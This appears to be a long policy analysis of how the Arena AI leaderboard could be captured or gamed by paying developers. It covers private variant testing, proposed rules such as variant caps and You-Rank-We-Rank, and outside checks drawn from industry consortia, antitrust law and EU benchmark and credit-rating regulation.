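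The formula also helps to assess a claim in TBPN Digest's summary that selling first place would ruin Arena even if a developer offered a nine-figure sum. At the October valuation, $100 million is about 3% of the company. The chance of discovery would surely be higher than 3%, because the sale would involve several employees and probably a strange-looking score. The claim is therefore convincing for a sale of rank, but much less so for a small favour that outsiders would hardly ever discover, such as moving a customer up the queue for private tests.

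### A simulation of a captured evaluator

Dave and colleagues used their simulated market to study evaluator capture, the loss of an evaluator's independence through income from those it evaluates. They compared the normal market with one in which the evaluator had become a company, which changed four rules:

- Each developer could submit several entries a round and keep the best score. Each extra entry cost 0.05 units of its research budget.
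- Paying developers got early information about new benchmarks, which moved their estimate of the scoring weights 70% of the way to the weights actually used.
- Four of the six developers had additional money for submissions. Two had 2.0 units each, and the others had 0.5 and 0.3.
- The evaluator kept the fees and could also receive money from investors.

Dave and colleagues ran this market 30 times with fixed decision rules and twice with language models making the decisions. Each run lasted 40 rounds. The gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction widened in both language-model runs, by 0.011 and 0.008. These changes are small compared with the published scores in the researchers' other runs, which averaged about 0.7.

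The effect on competition was inconsistent. The researchers measured concentration by adding up the squares of the developers' market shares, so a monopoly scores 1. Concentration rose by 0.041 under the fixed rules, which chance could easily explain, and fell by an average of 0.029 in the two language-model runs. The researchers had also expected customers to move to developers that invested in safety, but in the language-model runs a developer called Apex gained 8 percentage points of the market even though it had cut its safety spending. They attribute the gain to Apex being well placed to use the extra submissions.

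Two runs can only suggest a direction, and Dave and colleagues present the results that way. They also removed the usual delay in reporting scores, which maximises the effect of multiple submissions. A more serious limitation is that the simulated evaluator never decides whether to favour anyone. The researchers wrote the advantages for paying developers into the rules and left out the evaluator's reputation, competing evaluators and the disclosure of conflicts of interest. The simulation therefore can't test Arena's main defence, that fear for its reputation would keep an evaluator honest.

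The first rule resembles private testing on Arena. The second has no close equivalent in the text ranking, since a crowd has no secret scoring weights. But a developer who pays for feedback does learn what the crowd likes.

### Arena's case for its independence

Arena's central argument is that it sells neutrality. Developers would have no use for its evaluations if buyers and reporters thought the scores were for sale. Sacra accepts this reasoning and calls neutrality a structural part of the business. This reliance on neutrality gives Arena a strong reason to avoid an obvious scandal, but also a reason to keep any minor favours secret.

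Angelopoulos makes a different argument on the podcast *Frontier Systems*. He says "every game needs a ref" because developers can't be trusted to report their own results correctly. This is a fair reason not to rely on developers' announcements instead, since a company reporting on its own model has a more direct conflict of interest than Arena, which has many customers with opposing interests. The argument is less useful for comparing Arena with an evaluator that takes no money from developers.

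Arena also points to its openness. It publishes the code that calculates the ranking and part of its data, and concludes in its April policy that anyone can audit the leaderboard. Outsiders can check the method from the code, but the data sample is too small for them to recalculate the published scores or see whether a customer's private tests got priority. Between May 2025 and January 2026, Arena released about 145,000 battles and reported 50 million votes, a ratio of about 0.3%.

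Competition among customers also gives some protection. If Arena favoured Google, it would risk losing OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft, which can test their rivals' released models and would have good reason to complain about a suspicious score. But these companies can't see each other's private tests, and they would have no reason to object to an advantage they all shared, such as more testing capacity for paying customers, even if it left small developers waiting longer.

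### Is there evidence of favour?

The unequal sampling and private testing that Singh and colleagues documented took place in early 2025, months before Arena had a paid product, so fees for AI Evaluations can't explain them.

Arena publicly criticised Meta over Llama 4, and Willison reproduced the criticism. This is some evidence against favouritism, but it too dates from when Arena had no evaluation revenue to lose.

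More recent rankings suggest that payment does not buy a high place. Of the four customers that The Information named, only Google had a model in the text ranking's top ten in early September or late November 2026. Anthropic, which The Information did not name, held seven places in September and six in November. This is a crude test, because the list of customers was incomplete and Anthropic may also be one. It also can't detect whether customers gain an advantage of a few points.

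The Alignment Index deserves closer attention than a ranking by votes because its results depend more on how Arena defines a failure. Several models from OpenAI, reportedly an Arena customer, were near the top when Arena introduced the index. But OpenAI's models had also mostly held steady or risen when Arena added fact-checking to the text ranking, so they may be more reliable than their popularity suggests.

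There is no public evidence that Arena has favoured a developer in return for payment, but there has been little chance to find any. A proper test would repeat the 2025 audit with data from after the launch of AI Evaluations. It would need a list of Arena's customers to compare how often their models and other developers' models appear and how long each group waits for private tests.

### What a customer can demand

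A developer has little power over Arena as a ranked party, because it can't refuse a listing and may damage its reputation if it leaves without its rivals. It has more power as a customer, because it can stop buying evaluations on its own while its models stay in the ranking. It then loses the feedback but avoids the reputational risk of leaving. Usage-based pricing makes this threat more immediate, because Arena's revenue falls as soon as the customer stops testing.

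How much a customer's departure would hurt Arena depends on the customer's size. If one developer accounted for 20% of revenue at the June rate, losing it would cost Arena $20 million a year. The $200 million raised in October would cover that loss for ten years, so Arena could afford to refuse an unreasonable demand, although investors who had paid for rapid growth would be unhappy.

The largest developers can make this threat most credibly because, as Sacra warns, they could move Arena's kind of testing in-house. Smaller developers have fewer alternatives, particularly since Yupp, a startup that also collected users' choices between models, closed in March 2026. A small developer may need Arena's evaluations more but account for too little of its revenue to influence it.

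Arena is trying to depend less on developers. It sells evaluations to other businesses, and it has built a router called Max, which uses visitors' votes to choose a model for each request. Sacra expects the router and a related API to bring in steadier income from companies that run AI in their products. That income would reduce any one developer's influence over Arena, but the router would also give Arena a new conflict of interest, because it would be directing paying traffic to some of the developers it ranks and away from others.

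A developer with influence might not use it to slow the race. Large customers are more likely to ask for faster results and more tests than for a limit on private variants, because a limit would restrict them most. If one did ask for a limit, Arena would have to weigh this against other customers' wishes and its own revenue from testing. Cohere complained about fairness in 2024 and obtained a written promise before Arena had anything to sell.

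## Rules the leaderboard could adopt

Singh and colleagues ended their audit by proposing five changes to Arena, all of which they described as easy to implement. Arena has clearly adopted one of them. The table compares each proposal with LMArena's policy of 27 May 2025, published soon after the audit, and Arena's policy as of October 2026.

| Proposal | May 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every private score | No, only the developer sees it | No change |
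| Cap private variants | No, developers may test several | No change |
| Remove equal shares of open and closed models | No, a rule based on age, price and score | No, Arena decides case by case |
| Choose battles that reduce uncertainty | Fixed weights favouring new and leading models | "Typically uniform", with unspecified adjustments |
| List removed models | Yes, from 15 June | Yes |

The May policy also contained the three promises from LMArena's reply to the audit: an explicit right to test several variants, clear marking of retired models, and a "provisional" label after heavy private testing. The first is nearly the opposite of a cap, because it makes access more equal by allowing every developer to test several variants, as Meta had done.

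### Publishing every private score

The first proposal would keep the scores of all tested variants on the leaderboard permanently and have developers disclose how many they had tested before each launch. This would end selective publication, and readers could estimate how much of a winning score was luck, a question on which Arena and its critics disagreed.

If a developer tests 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. If the published scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard deviation of the variants' true strengths is about √(12² − 6.3²), or 10 points, and about 72% of the winner's lead over the average is real. If the standard deviation of the published scores is close to 6.3, almost all of the lead is luck.

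Developers would lose some secrecy under this rule, because rivals would learn how many candidates a developer had and how good they were. A developer might also hesitate to release a safer or cheaper variant if everyone could see that voters had preferred another one. Arena could reduce the loss of secrecy by publishing the scores under codenames after the launch.

A developer could get around the rule by testing its variants with its own raters and entering only the winner on Arena. It would still find the variant people liked best, but the Arena score would come from new votes, so luck in the earlier tests would not inflate it.

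Arena has not adopted the proposal. LMArena's reply describes publishing results only for publicly available models as a policy it has always had.

### Capping private variants

Singh and colleagues suggest allowing each developer at most three private variants at a time. This cap would limit both how much luck can raise a developer's best score and how many visitors' prompts the developer can collect. Luck would add about 5 points on average to the best score among three identical copies, compared with 13 among 27.

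"The Leaderboard Illusion" proposes a single cap of three places for each developer, rather than separate caps by model type or size, because outsiders cannot check what kind of model is behind an API. This would mainly constrain developers with several product lines. Google, for example, would have to divide its three places between its Gemini models and its open-weight Gemma models.

A developer could easily evade a limit on simultaneous tests by testing 27 variants in nine rounds of three. Elsewhere in the audit, Singh and colleagues propose capping the number of tests for each model launch, which would prevent this. Arena would then have to decide which tests belong to which launch, and developers could dispute its decisions.

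The only limit Arena states on the number of tests is its own capacity. The closest it came to discouraging large numbers of them was the "provisional" label for models whose developers had tested more than ten variants in parallel. By the audit's count for the main leaderboard, Meta's 27 variants would have triggered the label, but Google's ten would not. According to its changelog, on 18 September 2025 Arena introduced the "preliminary" tag, which has no such threshold.

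### Removing old models

The audit found that Arena retired open models more often than proprietary ones. Singh and colleagues therefore propose that Arena retire the bottom 30% of each group (proprietary, open-weight and open-source) once scores have settled.

That would treat the groups equally but spread the votes across more models. Applied once to the 243 models in the audit, the rule would have retired about 73 and left 170 active, instead of the 38 that were active at the time. With the same number of visitors, the average active model would have received less than a quarter as many votes, and its margin of error would have shrunk more slowly. Developers could also protect a mediocre model by entering weaker ones to fill the bottom of its group.

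In May 2025 Arena kept its old "and/or" rule on newer and cheaper models. Singh and colleagues had objected that terms such as "same series" were undefined and that prices change and differ between hosts. Arena now reserves the right to retire models and gives similar conditions only as examples, so outsiders have even less to check its decisions against.

Maintaining a public list of removed models takes Arena almost no effort, and Arena has kept its promise to do so. The list covers models that Arena has retired from battles, but Singh and colleagues also wanted it to include models that Arena no longer shows regularly. They also suggested quarterly reports on how often each model appears and which models Arena has tested, but Arena's policy doesn't include these reports.

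### Choosing which models meet

The fourth proposal comes from the founders' own 2024 paper. It would choose pairs of models according to how much one more vote should reduce the uncertainty about their win rate. If a pair has n votes and its results have variance σ², the chance of choosing it is proportional to

√(σ²/n) − √(σ²/(n + 1))

The first term is the current standard error, and the second is the standard error after one more vote. If two pairs had the same variance, the site would show one with 100 votes about 31 times as often as one with 1,000. It would also favour evenly matched pairs, because their results vary most.

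Visitors would see more obscure models and fewer of the best ones, and Arena says visitors enjoy the leading models more. Developers can also exploit the formula, because every new variant starts with no votes and so gets priority. Without a cap on variants, the formula would favor the developers that enter the most.

Singh and colleagues found no evidence that Arena was using the formula. Arena's May 2025 policy gave a new model a weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes and a weight of 1 after that, while the top ten models had a weight of 3. These weights at least let a developer check whether its model was appearing as often as it should, but the present policy has no such numbers.

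Arena reweights battles to correct its scores for uneven sampling. According to an earlier copy of the changelog, it improved this method in July 2025, but the change also led to wider margins of error and more ties.

### Counting only votes cast after release

More simply, the leaderboard could discard the votes from a model's private test when the model goes on sale. This would remove the effect of luck in that test from the model's score, rather than only labelling it.

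The main drawback is that developers would have to wait until after launch day to quote a reliable Arena score. After 1,000 fresh votes, the minimum for a listing, the 95% margin is still about ±21 points, wider than the gap between first and tenth place in early September 2026. Arena would also lose some of the publicity it gets from launches.

A developer with an unlucky score might release a slightly altered model under a new version number and try again. Its repeated attempts would then be public, so others could at least count them.

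Arena has not made this a general rule, but it has restricted a model's scores to later votes. On 12 July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards, including coding and search, using only votes cast on or after 1 July. The model had been on those leaderboards since June. Arena gave no reason in its changelog.

### Showing ties

If Arena ranked near-equal models as tied, a few points of luck would matter less. Its current table gives every model a unique rank and shows ties only in the rank spread.

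Arena used to publish only the best place in that range, so several models could share first. This favoured models with uncertain scores, such as new ones, as LMArena explains in the announcement of its present ranking method. In late November 2026, for example, the leader's interval began at 1517. Under the old display, a model with a score of 1500 and only 1,000 votes would have tied for first, because its interval would have reached 1521. With 5,000 votes, its interval would have ended at about 1510 and it would have been third.

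Arena currently gives equal weight to each model's best and worst possible ranks, but anyone who reads only the rank column sees a single winner. Arena could instead sort models into groups without ranking them within each group. Hays and colleagues mention this as a way to change developers' incentives.

Models are hard to sort into groups because model A may overlap with B, and B with C, even though A is clearly better than C. Wherever Arena drew the line between groups, a developer just below it would have the same reason to look for a few extra points as a developer just below first place has now. But there would be fewer lines than there are ranks, so fewer developers would be close to one.

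### Ranking the model on sale

After the dispute over Llama 4 Maverick, Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Requiring the ranked model to be the same one the developer releases would prevent rankings based on a different version.

One such rule is the written confirmation that Arena now requires for early listings. Arena has also corrected smaller mismatches, according to its changelog. In December 2025 it renamed xAI's Grok 4 Fast entry to show which variant it had ranked. In August 2026 it replaced scores for two Nvidia image generators that had come from another company's servers with scores from the models' own servers.

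The rule has gaps. Arena's steps for ordinary private tests do not mention such a confirmation. A developer that hosts its own model could recognise requests from Arena and answer them with a special version. After the required 30 days of access, it could also replace the model it sells with a cheaper one under the same name.

Arena could look for such substitutions by buying ordinary access to the model and comparing its answers with those on the site. This would cost money, and the results would not be conclusive because models often answer the same prompt differently each time. But it would catch a difference as large as the one between Meta's two versions of Maverick.

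### You-Rank-We-Rank

None of these rules prevents a developer from publicly entering several near-copies of a model and benefiting from whichever does best. A ban on copies would be hard to enforce, because Arena cannot inspect the weights of closed models and developers can make small changes to disguise a copy. In March 2026 Hays and colleagues proposed a method called You-Rank-We-Rank, which makes clones nearly useless without having to identify them. It has four steps:

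1. Each developer ranks its own models from best to worst.
2. The venue calculates scores from the votes as usual.
3. The venue lowers any model's score that is higher than the score of a model its developer placed above it. The new score is the lowest among that model and all those above it in the developer's order.
4. The venue ranks all developers' models by the corrected scores.

Suppose a developer ranks its models A, B, C, and a rival's model has a score of 1507.

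| Developer's order | Score from votes | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1503 | 1503 |
| B | 1511 | 1503 |
| C | 1496 | 1496 |

B scored higher than A in the votes, which contradicts the developer's order, so B drops to A's score. C is already lower than both and keeps its own score. The rival now comes first, although B would have beaten it by four points without the correction. B would have kept its 1511 points and won if the developer had ranked it first, but the developer had to choose the order before seeing the scores.

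This is why clones stop helping. Suppose two identical copies of a model score 1497 and 1509 by chance. At present, the developer's best score is 1509. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, the developer must name one copy as the better, and it has an even chance of naming either. If it names the copy that scored 1509, its best score is still 1509. If it names the other, both copies end up with 1497. Its best score therefore averages 1503, the same as for a single copy.

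### How strong the guarantee is

Hays and colleagues prove that a developer can gain almost nothing by submitting anything other than one entry for each distinct model, whatever order it submits them in. They state that any gain is at most on the order of 1/√s, where s is the number of votes for each pair of models, so four times as many votes would halve the limit.

The small remaining gain comes from the clone's effect as an extra competitor, which slightly shifts all the scores. The proof limits this effect to

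C/√m + C_m/√s

where m is the number of models and C and C_m are constants, the second of which depends on m. The guarantee therefore needs many models as well as many votes. The paper does not give values for the constants, so the formula cannot show how large the gain might be on a leaderboard with only 30 votes per pair.

Hays and colleagues repeated their simulation of clones on Arena's leaderboards using You-Rank-We-Rank. The gains from cloning averaged about zero, even with five clones. Some models in the middle of the rankings still rose by up to about two places, compared with about eight under the present method.

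The proof assumes the same idealised voters and concern for first places as the paper's theorem about clones. It also assumes that every pair of models has the same number of votes, that no model is overwhelmingly stronger than another, and that all models enter at once.

The method can also make a ranking more accurate, because a developer's order adds information. If every developer orders its models correctly, the correction cannot increase the largest error in the scores. In simulations, the corrected rankings were closer to the true order than the present method's, often by dozens of pairs. This advantage lasted until noise in developers' judgements put about as many pairs in the wrong order as there were models. For a ranking of 300 models, that is only about 300 of almost 45,000 pairs, or less than 1%.

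### What could go wrong with it

A developer may not know which of its models voters will prefer. If it ranks model A above model B, but B is 40 points stronger, B's score stays capped at A's however many votes arrive. Hays and colleagues offer a version that applies the cap only when the two models' confidence intervals overlap. With enough votes, the intervals separate and the cap no longer applies. The researchers also suggest that developers use private tests to learn the right order, provided the public score comes from new votes.

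Developers might also deliberately submit a false order. Suppose a developer's closed model is slightly better than its open-weight model, but the only ranking either could top is the one for open-weight models. Under an honest order, an unlucky score for the closed model could cap the open model's score, so the developer would do better to put the open model first. Applying the correction separately within each ranking removes this incentive, but then two models could appear in one order in the overall table and in the opposite order in a narrower one.

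A more serious weakness for Arena is that models arrive one after another. A developer could enter a copy, see its score, and then enter a second copy above it. Nothing caps the model at the top, so the developer could continue until one copy got a lucky score. Hays and colleagues acknowledge this attack and leave the solution to future work. Arena could not simply forbid developers to put new models on top, because a real successor is usually better and would be capped at its predecessor's score. A limit on how often each developer can change its top model might help, though it would delay real improvements.

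The method also depends on knowing who made each model. A developer could get around both this method and a cap on variants by asking a partner to enter a copy under another name. Arena's current policy makes this harder by accepting models only from their original makers. In May 2025, it accepted some models that other companies had built on.

Arena has not adopted You-Rank-We-Rank. Neither its October policy nor its changelog up to 26 October 2026 mentions asking developers to rank their models. It could test the idea with little effort by collecting developers' rankings of their own models and publishing the corrected leaderboard beside the ordinary one.

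### Why a dominant venue would bind itself

A dominant leaderboard can keep its rules loose without losing many developers. Arena's main reason to accept strict rules, even if it loses some revenue, is that its customers pay for scores that outsiders believe. A precise public rule makes favouritism easier to detect, so outsiders have more reason to trust the scores. It also helps Arena refuse a large customer that wants extra tests, because Arena can point to a limit that applies to everyone. The current wording, which allows several variants "subject to our system's constraints", does neither, because almost any division of capacity would comply.

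Arena has mostly adopted rules that do little to restrict its testing business, such as labels, a list of retired models and written confirmations. It has not adopted the two that would restrict it most, a cap and the publication of every score. Some of its commitments have also weakened. In May 2025 it promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July, so that anyone could reproduce the ranking. Under its April 2026 policy, it offers only "a fraction" of the data, although it has released the ranking code under a licence that lets anyone use it.

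Arena seems to have responded most to public criticism backed by evidence. Cohere's private complaint in 2024 probably contributed to a new policy, and the published audit led to the three promises of 2025. The Llama 4 dispute had a slower effect. Arena said in April 2025 that it was updating its policies, but the policy it published seven weeks later did not require developers to confirm that the model they released was the one tested. Arena had added that requirement by April 2026.

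Arena also fixes some problems without a scandal. It credited users' suggestions for the change in how it shows ranks. In May 2026, when it began counting votes from a new kind of battle, it disclosed that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model the visitor had been talking to, and it corrected the scores for both effects. Such corrections improve the ranking without taking a service away from any customer.

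Customers may now put pressure on Arena too. When Arena changed two of its measures for agents in autumn 2026, it explained the changes at length because it wanted "the community and our customers" to understand them. Developers that pay for evaluations have good reason to want clear and stable methods, but less reason to want a limit on how much they can test.

Arena can still change its rules alone. In 2024 LMSYS promised to involve the community in deciding any changes to the evaluation process. In its current policy, Arena says only that community feedback drives many changes. The policy gives developers and voters no way to block a change or enforce an earlier promise.

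## Checks from outside: rivals, joint bodies and regulators

Arena writes its own rules and can withdraw them. A developer that objects to a rule can leave, complain, or hope that somebody else can bind Arena. Outside checks, most of which come from other industries, affect these options differently.

| Check | Makes leaving easier | Strengthens complaints | Constrains the venue |
|---|---|---|---|
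| Rival rankings | Yes, if outsiders use them | Slightly | Only through competition |
| Industry body | No | Yes | Yes, in its members' interest |
| Conditional pledge to leave | Yes | Yes, as a threat | Only if the threat is credible |
| Regulation of benchmarks | No, and it can forbid leaving | Yes | Yes |
| Standards for evaluators | No | Slightly | Only if the venue adopts them |
| More careful reporting | Yes, because rank matters less | No | No |

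### Being ranked in several places

In the exit game, a developer lost 10 by leaving alone and 3 by staying. Suppose instead that a developer loses the full 10 only if it is absent from every ranking, and that leaving one venue loses it a part of the 10 proportional to that venue's share of attention. A developer that gets no useful feedback from Arena would then leave without waiting for others once Arena's share fell below 30%. If the feedback were worth 1 to the developer, Arena's share would have to fall below 20%.

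This assumes that good results elsewhere make up for an absence from the leaderboard, and the evidence from other industries is mixed. Such results seem to have protected business schools missing from some rankings, but not Hannover Re after Moody's downgraded it.

More rankings also give developers more results to choose from when they advertise. Suppose eleven developers are equally good and each ranking picks its winner independently. With one ranking, each developer has a 9% chance of coming first. With four, the chance of coming first at least once is 32%. With fourteen, the number of leaderboards that Arena alone offered by late 2026, it is 74%, and on average about eight of the eleven could announce a first place somewhere. Real rankings overlap, so the true number would be lower. Readers who notice how many developers claim a first place may stop caring about such claims, which would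 give developers less reason to stay on any leaderboard, but readers who see only one announcement will be misled.

Competition could also make leaderboards more lenient. A new ranking that relies on votes could attract developers by offering them more private tests than Arena does. A rival that can test any model on sale has less need to please developers.

A rival leaderboard with a fixed test can hide its questions so that developers can't prepare for them directly. Dave and colleagues found that, in their simulated market, hiding the questions and their weights brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few, depending on which abilities the hidden version rewarded. Adding a rival leaderboard therefore doesn't guarantee a better measure.

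### Bodies that the ranked companies run together

Database sellers had a similar problem in the 1980s. They ran their own versions of a common test of transaction processing (recording events such as bank withdrawals) and advertised the results that suited them. In August 1988 eight companies formed the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) to agree on one set of rules. To publish a TPC result, a company needs approval from an independent auditor certified by the council and must release a full report on the system it tested, including the price. If others challenge the result, a technical board examines the complaint and the council decides.

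In 1993 the Standish Group, a research firm, accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database only to raise its score on the council's first test. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules, which did not forbid such features. The council then banned them. In 2009 it fined Oracle $10,000 for advertising its database as faster than IBM's before publishing a result to support the claim. The fine was trivial for Oracle, but the complaint led to a public ruling and a penalty, which is more than Cohere's complaint to Arena achieved in 2024.

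MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, runs MLPerf, a family of tests that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Companies submit their own measurements with the code behind them, and other submitters inspect these before MLCommons publishes each round of results. Competitors have the skill and motive to find errors. But a company can withdraw a disappointing result before publication, so companies can still choose which results to publish.

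Both bodies mainly measure speed, and another laboratory can repeat those measurements. A council for Arena could not repeat visitors' votes in the same way, but it could check how often each model appeared, how many variants each developer tested and whose private tests went first. Developers cannot currently see this information about their rivals.

If developers ran such a council, its voting rule would affect whether it could cap private variants. If each developer had one vote and the council decided by majority, the eight smaller developers could impose a cap on the three largest, but those three might then leave and take the models that visitors most want to try. If a cap needed nine of the eleven votes, the three could block it. Buyers and future competitors would have no vote, and the eleven developers might agree on tests that made all their models look better than they are.

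*An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations*, from 2023, proposes a consortium of developers and outside evaluators, partly to prevent races to the bottom. It concerns dangerous abilities rather than popularity, but evaluators with their own votes could also resist developers on a leaderboard's council.

A joint body could also change who pays. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that leading developers pool money in a common fund for independent assessments, with the first contribution coming through the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. If developers committed their payments for several years, a dissatisfied one could not punish an evaluator by taking its money elsewhere. But the developers would still collectively influence the fund unless someone else chose the evaluators. The Forum's own report on outside assessments describes how its members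 arrange them "where appropriate", which leaves each company much discretion.

### Pledges that depend on others

Developers that want to leave together can each sign a promise that takes effect only when enough others have signed. American states use this method in the National Popular Vote compact. Each member state promises to give its presidential electors to the winner of the national vote, but only once the members together hold a majority of the electors.

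The required number of signatures must be high enough to protect the signers. In the exit game, each developer gets −3 from staying if Arena's feedback is worth nothing to it.

| Signatures required, out of eleven | Payoff to each signer if only the signers leave |
|---|---|
| 7 | −4 |
| 8 | −3 |
| 9 | −2 |
| 11 | 0 |

If the pledge requires nine signatures, a developer that wants everyone to leave loses nothing by signing. Either too few others sign and it stays on Arena, or at least eight rivals leave with it. If exactly nine sign, the other two would also prefer to leave, since staying gives −3 and leaving −1. But if Arena's feedback is worth 2 to each developer, staying gives −1, and a pledge makes every signer better off only if all eleven sign, so one developer that is satisfied with Arena could block it.

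The threshold for a pledge could instead be the share of attention its signers receive. In the earlier example, where Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each receive a quarter of outsiders' attention, those three and one smaller developer are enough. If the four leave together, each of the big three loses 2.9 and the smaller developer loses 2.3, whereas each would lose 3 by staying. The other seven would then leave too.

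Signing in public might look like an admission that a developer does badly on Arena. A trusted third party could keep the signatures secret until enough developers had signed.

A pledge to stay on the leaderboard but stop tuning models for it also needs a penalty. Signers could leave a deposit that they would forfeit for cheating, but it would have to be large because tuning is hard to detect. A promise to limit private variants is easier to enforce if Arena publishes how many each developer tests. Cheating would then be nearly certain to be detected, so a deposit slightly larger than the gain from cheating would be enough.

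### The law on boycotts

Competitors who agree to stop dealing with another company can break the law even if each could lawfully stop on its own. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some boycotts almost automatically, mainly those in which powerful firms cut a competitor off from suppliers or customers. Arena ranks models rather than developing them, so a court would probably weigh the harm of a boycott against its benefits.

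Developers that agreed to leave Arena together could face an antitrust challenge based on *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists*, a 1986 Supreme Court decision. Dentists in Indiana had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers, which used them to decide whether a treatment was necessary. The dentists argued that insurers would make poor decisions if they relied on X-rays alone. The Court held the agreement unlawful, even without proof that it had raised prices, because it withheld information that customers wanted to judge a purchase. If the developers said they left because Arena's ranking misleads buyers, they would be making much the same argument as the dentists. But they could point out that buyers have other rankings and can try the models themselves.

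Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, unless they bring benefits that consumers share and meet other conditions. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks this rule up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In the United States, Arena could also sue for three times its losses.

Conditional pledges increase this risk because a signed pledge is written evidence of an agreement. The law schools faced less of it, since they seem to have left *U.S. News* without an agreement. An agreement to stop tuning has a separate problem, because it is a promise to compete less and some tuning improves the product.

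Developers have safer options. Each can decide alone to leave the leaderboard or limit its own private tests, and explain why. They can also ask Arena or a legislature for a rule that would apply to everyone. A cap on private tests that Arena chose to impose would carry less legal risk than one developers agreed among themselves.

### What the EU requires of financial benchmarks

The closest legal model for regulating a dominant ranking is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/1011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the Benchmarks Regulation. It covers financial benchmarks, which are published figures that determine payments under other contracts, as when a mortgage rate follows a market interest rate. Some of the duties it imposes deal with problems like those developers have complained about at Arena.

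| Duty of a benchmark's administrator | What it could mean for Arena |
|---|---|
| Separate any business that may create a conflict of interest, and disclose conflicts | Keep the staff who run the ranking apart from those who sell evaluations |
| Maintain a permanent oversight function that reviews the method at least once a year | Give a committee a say over sampling and private testing |
| Give notice of important changes, and publish comments and replies | Let developers and voters object before a rule changes |
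| Keep data and records of discretionary decisions for at least five years | Let an auditor reconstruct how often each model appeared, and why |
| Have complaints investigated by people who were not involved | Give a developer in Cohere's position an independent answer |
| For critical benchmarks, appoint an external auditor to report at least once a year | Check whether paying customers get better treatment |

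If an administrator's ownership or other business creates a conflict of interest that the administrator cannot adequately reduce, the authority can require independent oversight that includes users and contributors. If that fails, the authority can make the administrator give up either the conflicting business or the benchmark.

The regulation also limits exit. Euribor, an important interest rate, was calculated from the rates at which a panel of banks thought banks could borrow. Flanagan (2013) reported that five of the 44 banks had left the panel by February 2013, after the scandal over manipulation of Libor, a similar rate. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, welcomed plans to compel banks to take part. According to *Lawmakers rush to double Euribor panel membership*, an article on the finance site Risk.net, so many banks had left that the panel was too small for a planned new method.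 Lawmakers rushed through the power to compel contributions, and the European Commission designated Euribor a critical benchmark. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/1122* (2021) still listed it as critical.

Under the regulation, a supervised contributor that wants to leave a critical benchmark must give notice. The authority can make it continue for up to four weeks while it assesses the effect. If the departure threatens to make the benchmark less representative of the market, the authority can require contributions for up to 12 months at a time and five years in total. It can also require companies that have never contributed to start. The obligation ends early if, for example, users can switch cheaply to an acceptable substitute.

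Leaving was fairly easy for the Euribor banks, and regulators intervened to protect the people who relied on the rate. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to keep giving Arena access to their models. That would protect readers of the ranking but remove what little choice developers have about taking part. The rule would be fairer if developers also got the oversight, audits and independent complaints procedure that the Benchmarks Regulation provides.

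There is little case for compulsion at present, because buyers have other rankings and Arena is far from the scale that led the EU to intervene. Under EU rules, a benchmark is critical if it supports contracts and funds worth at least €500 billion. The threshold can drop to €400 billion if the benchmark has few or no suitable substitutes and its loss would seriously harm markets or the wider economy, and national authorities can agree to waive even that minimum. Polymarket's contracts on Arena's table had a volume of about $202 million over fifteen months.

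The Benchmarks Regulation doesn't cover Arena today either. Its definition of a benchmark requires a link to credit agreements, investment funds or instruments on European trading venues, and Arena's use by Kalshi and Polymarket doesn't appear to meet it. Since January 2026 most of the rules have also applied only to critical and significant benchmarks and two kinds of climate benchmark, a change the European Union made to reduce the burden on less important benchmarks. A similar law for AI leaderboards could start with rules on disclosure and complaints, and require external audits only for leaderboards that outsiders rely on heavily.

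### What credit and ESG raters must disclose

Rules on credit-rating agencies are more relevant to Arena's income. The EU's 2009 regulation, as amended, requires an agency to name any rated customer that provides more than 5% of its annual revenue. At Arena's June 2026 revenue rate of $100 million a year, a similar rule would require it to name every developer that paid more than $5 million a year. Outsiders could then begin to judge how much Arena would lose if a large customer left.

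The regulation also addresses shopping for ratings. Agencies must publish information about structured investments that issuers submit for a preliminary rating, even if the issuers never buy a final one. A similar rule for Arena would reveal how many variants each developer had tested, though not necessarily their scores.

A credit rating agency that rates a company without being asked has to label the rating as unsolicited and state whether the company took part. Arena could likewise label models it lists without their developers' agreement. This would make it slightly easier for a developer to leave, because outsiders could see that it had chosen not to cooperate, though they might still interpret the label as a sign of weakness.

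Credit rating agencies may not advise the companies they rate on matters such as their legal structure or assets. A strict version of this rule for AI could stop Arena from telling developers where their models are weak, which is part of what it sells. The EU's 2024 regulation on environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which has applied since July 2026, requires raters to disclose their methods and generally bars the company that issues the ratings from also offering consulting.

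### AI laws and standards for evaluators

The provisions on evaluators in new AI laws concern safety audits rather than public rankings. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them. Signatories to a code of practice on how to comply commit to using qualified independent evaluators, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), and the European Commission has worked with experts on what independence should require. The White House accord of September 2026 also concerns developers' own models and safety audits.

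The American states show the same pattern. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists five state laws and three proposals as of October 2026. None of the eight, as the survey describes them, sets rules for a leaderboard that ranks models by popularity. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have yearly audits of catastrophic risks. Connecticut is starting a trial with up to five approved evaluators, and Virginia has commissioned a study.

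California's law, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), comes closest to addressing payment. It requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must consider whether an organisation is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An organisation may charge those companies reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. Arena's usage-based fees would apparently comply with this rule, which would therefore do nothing about its financial interest in selling more tests. The law also doesn't require any developer to undergo an audit.

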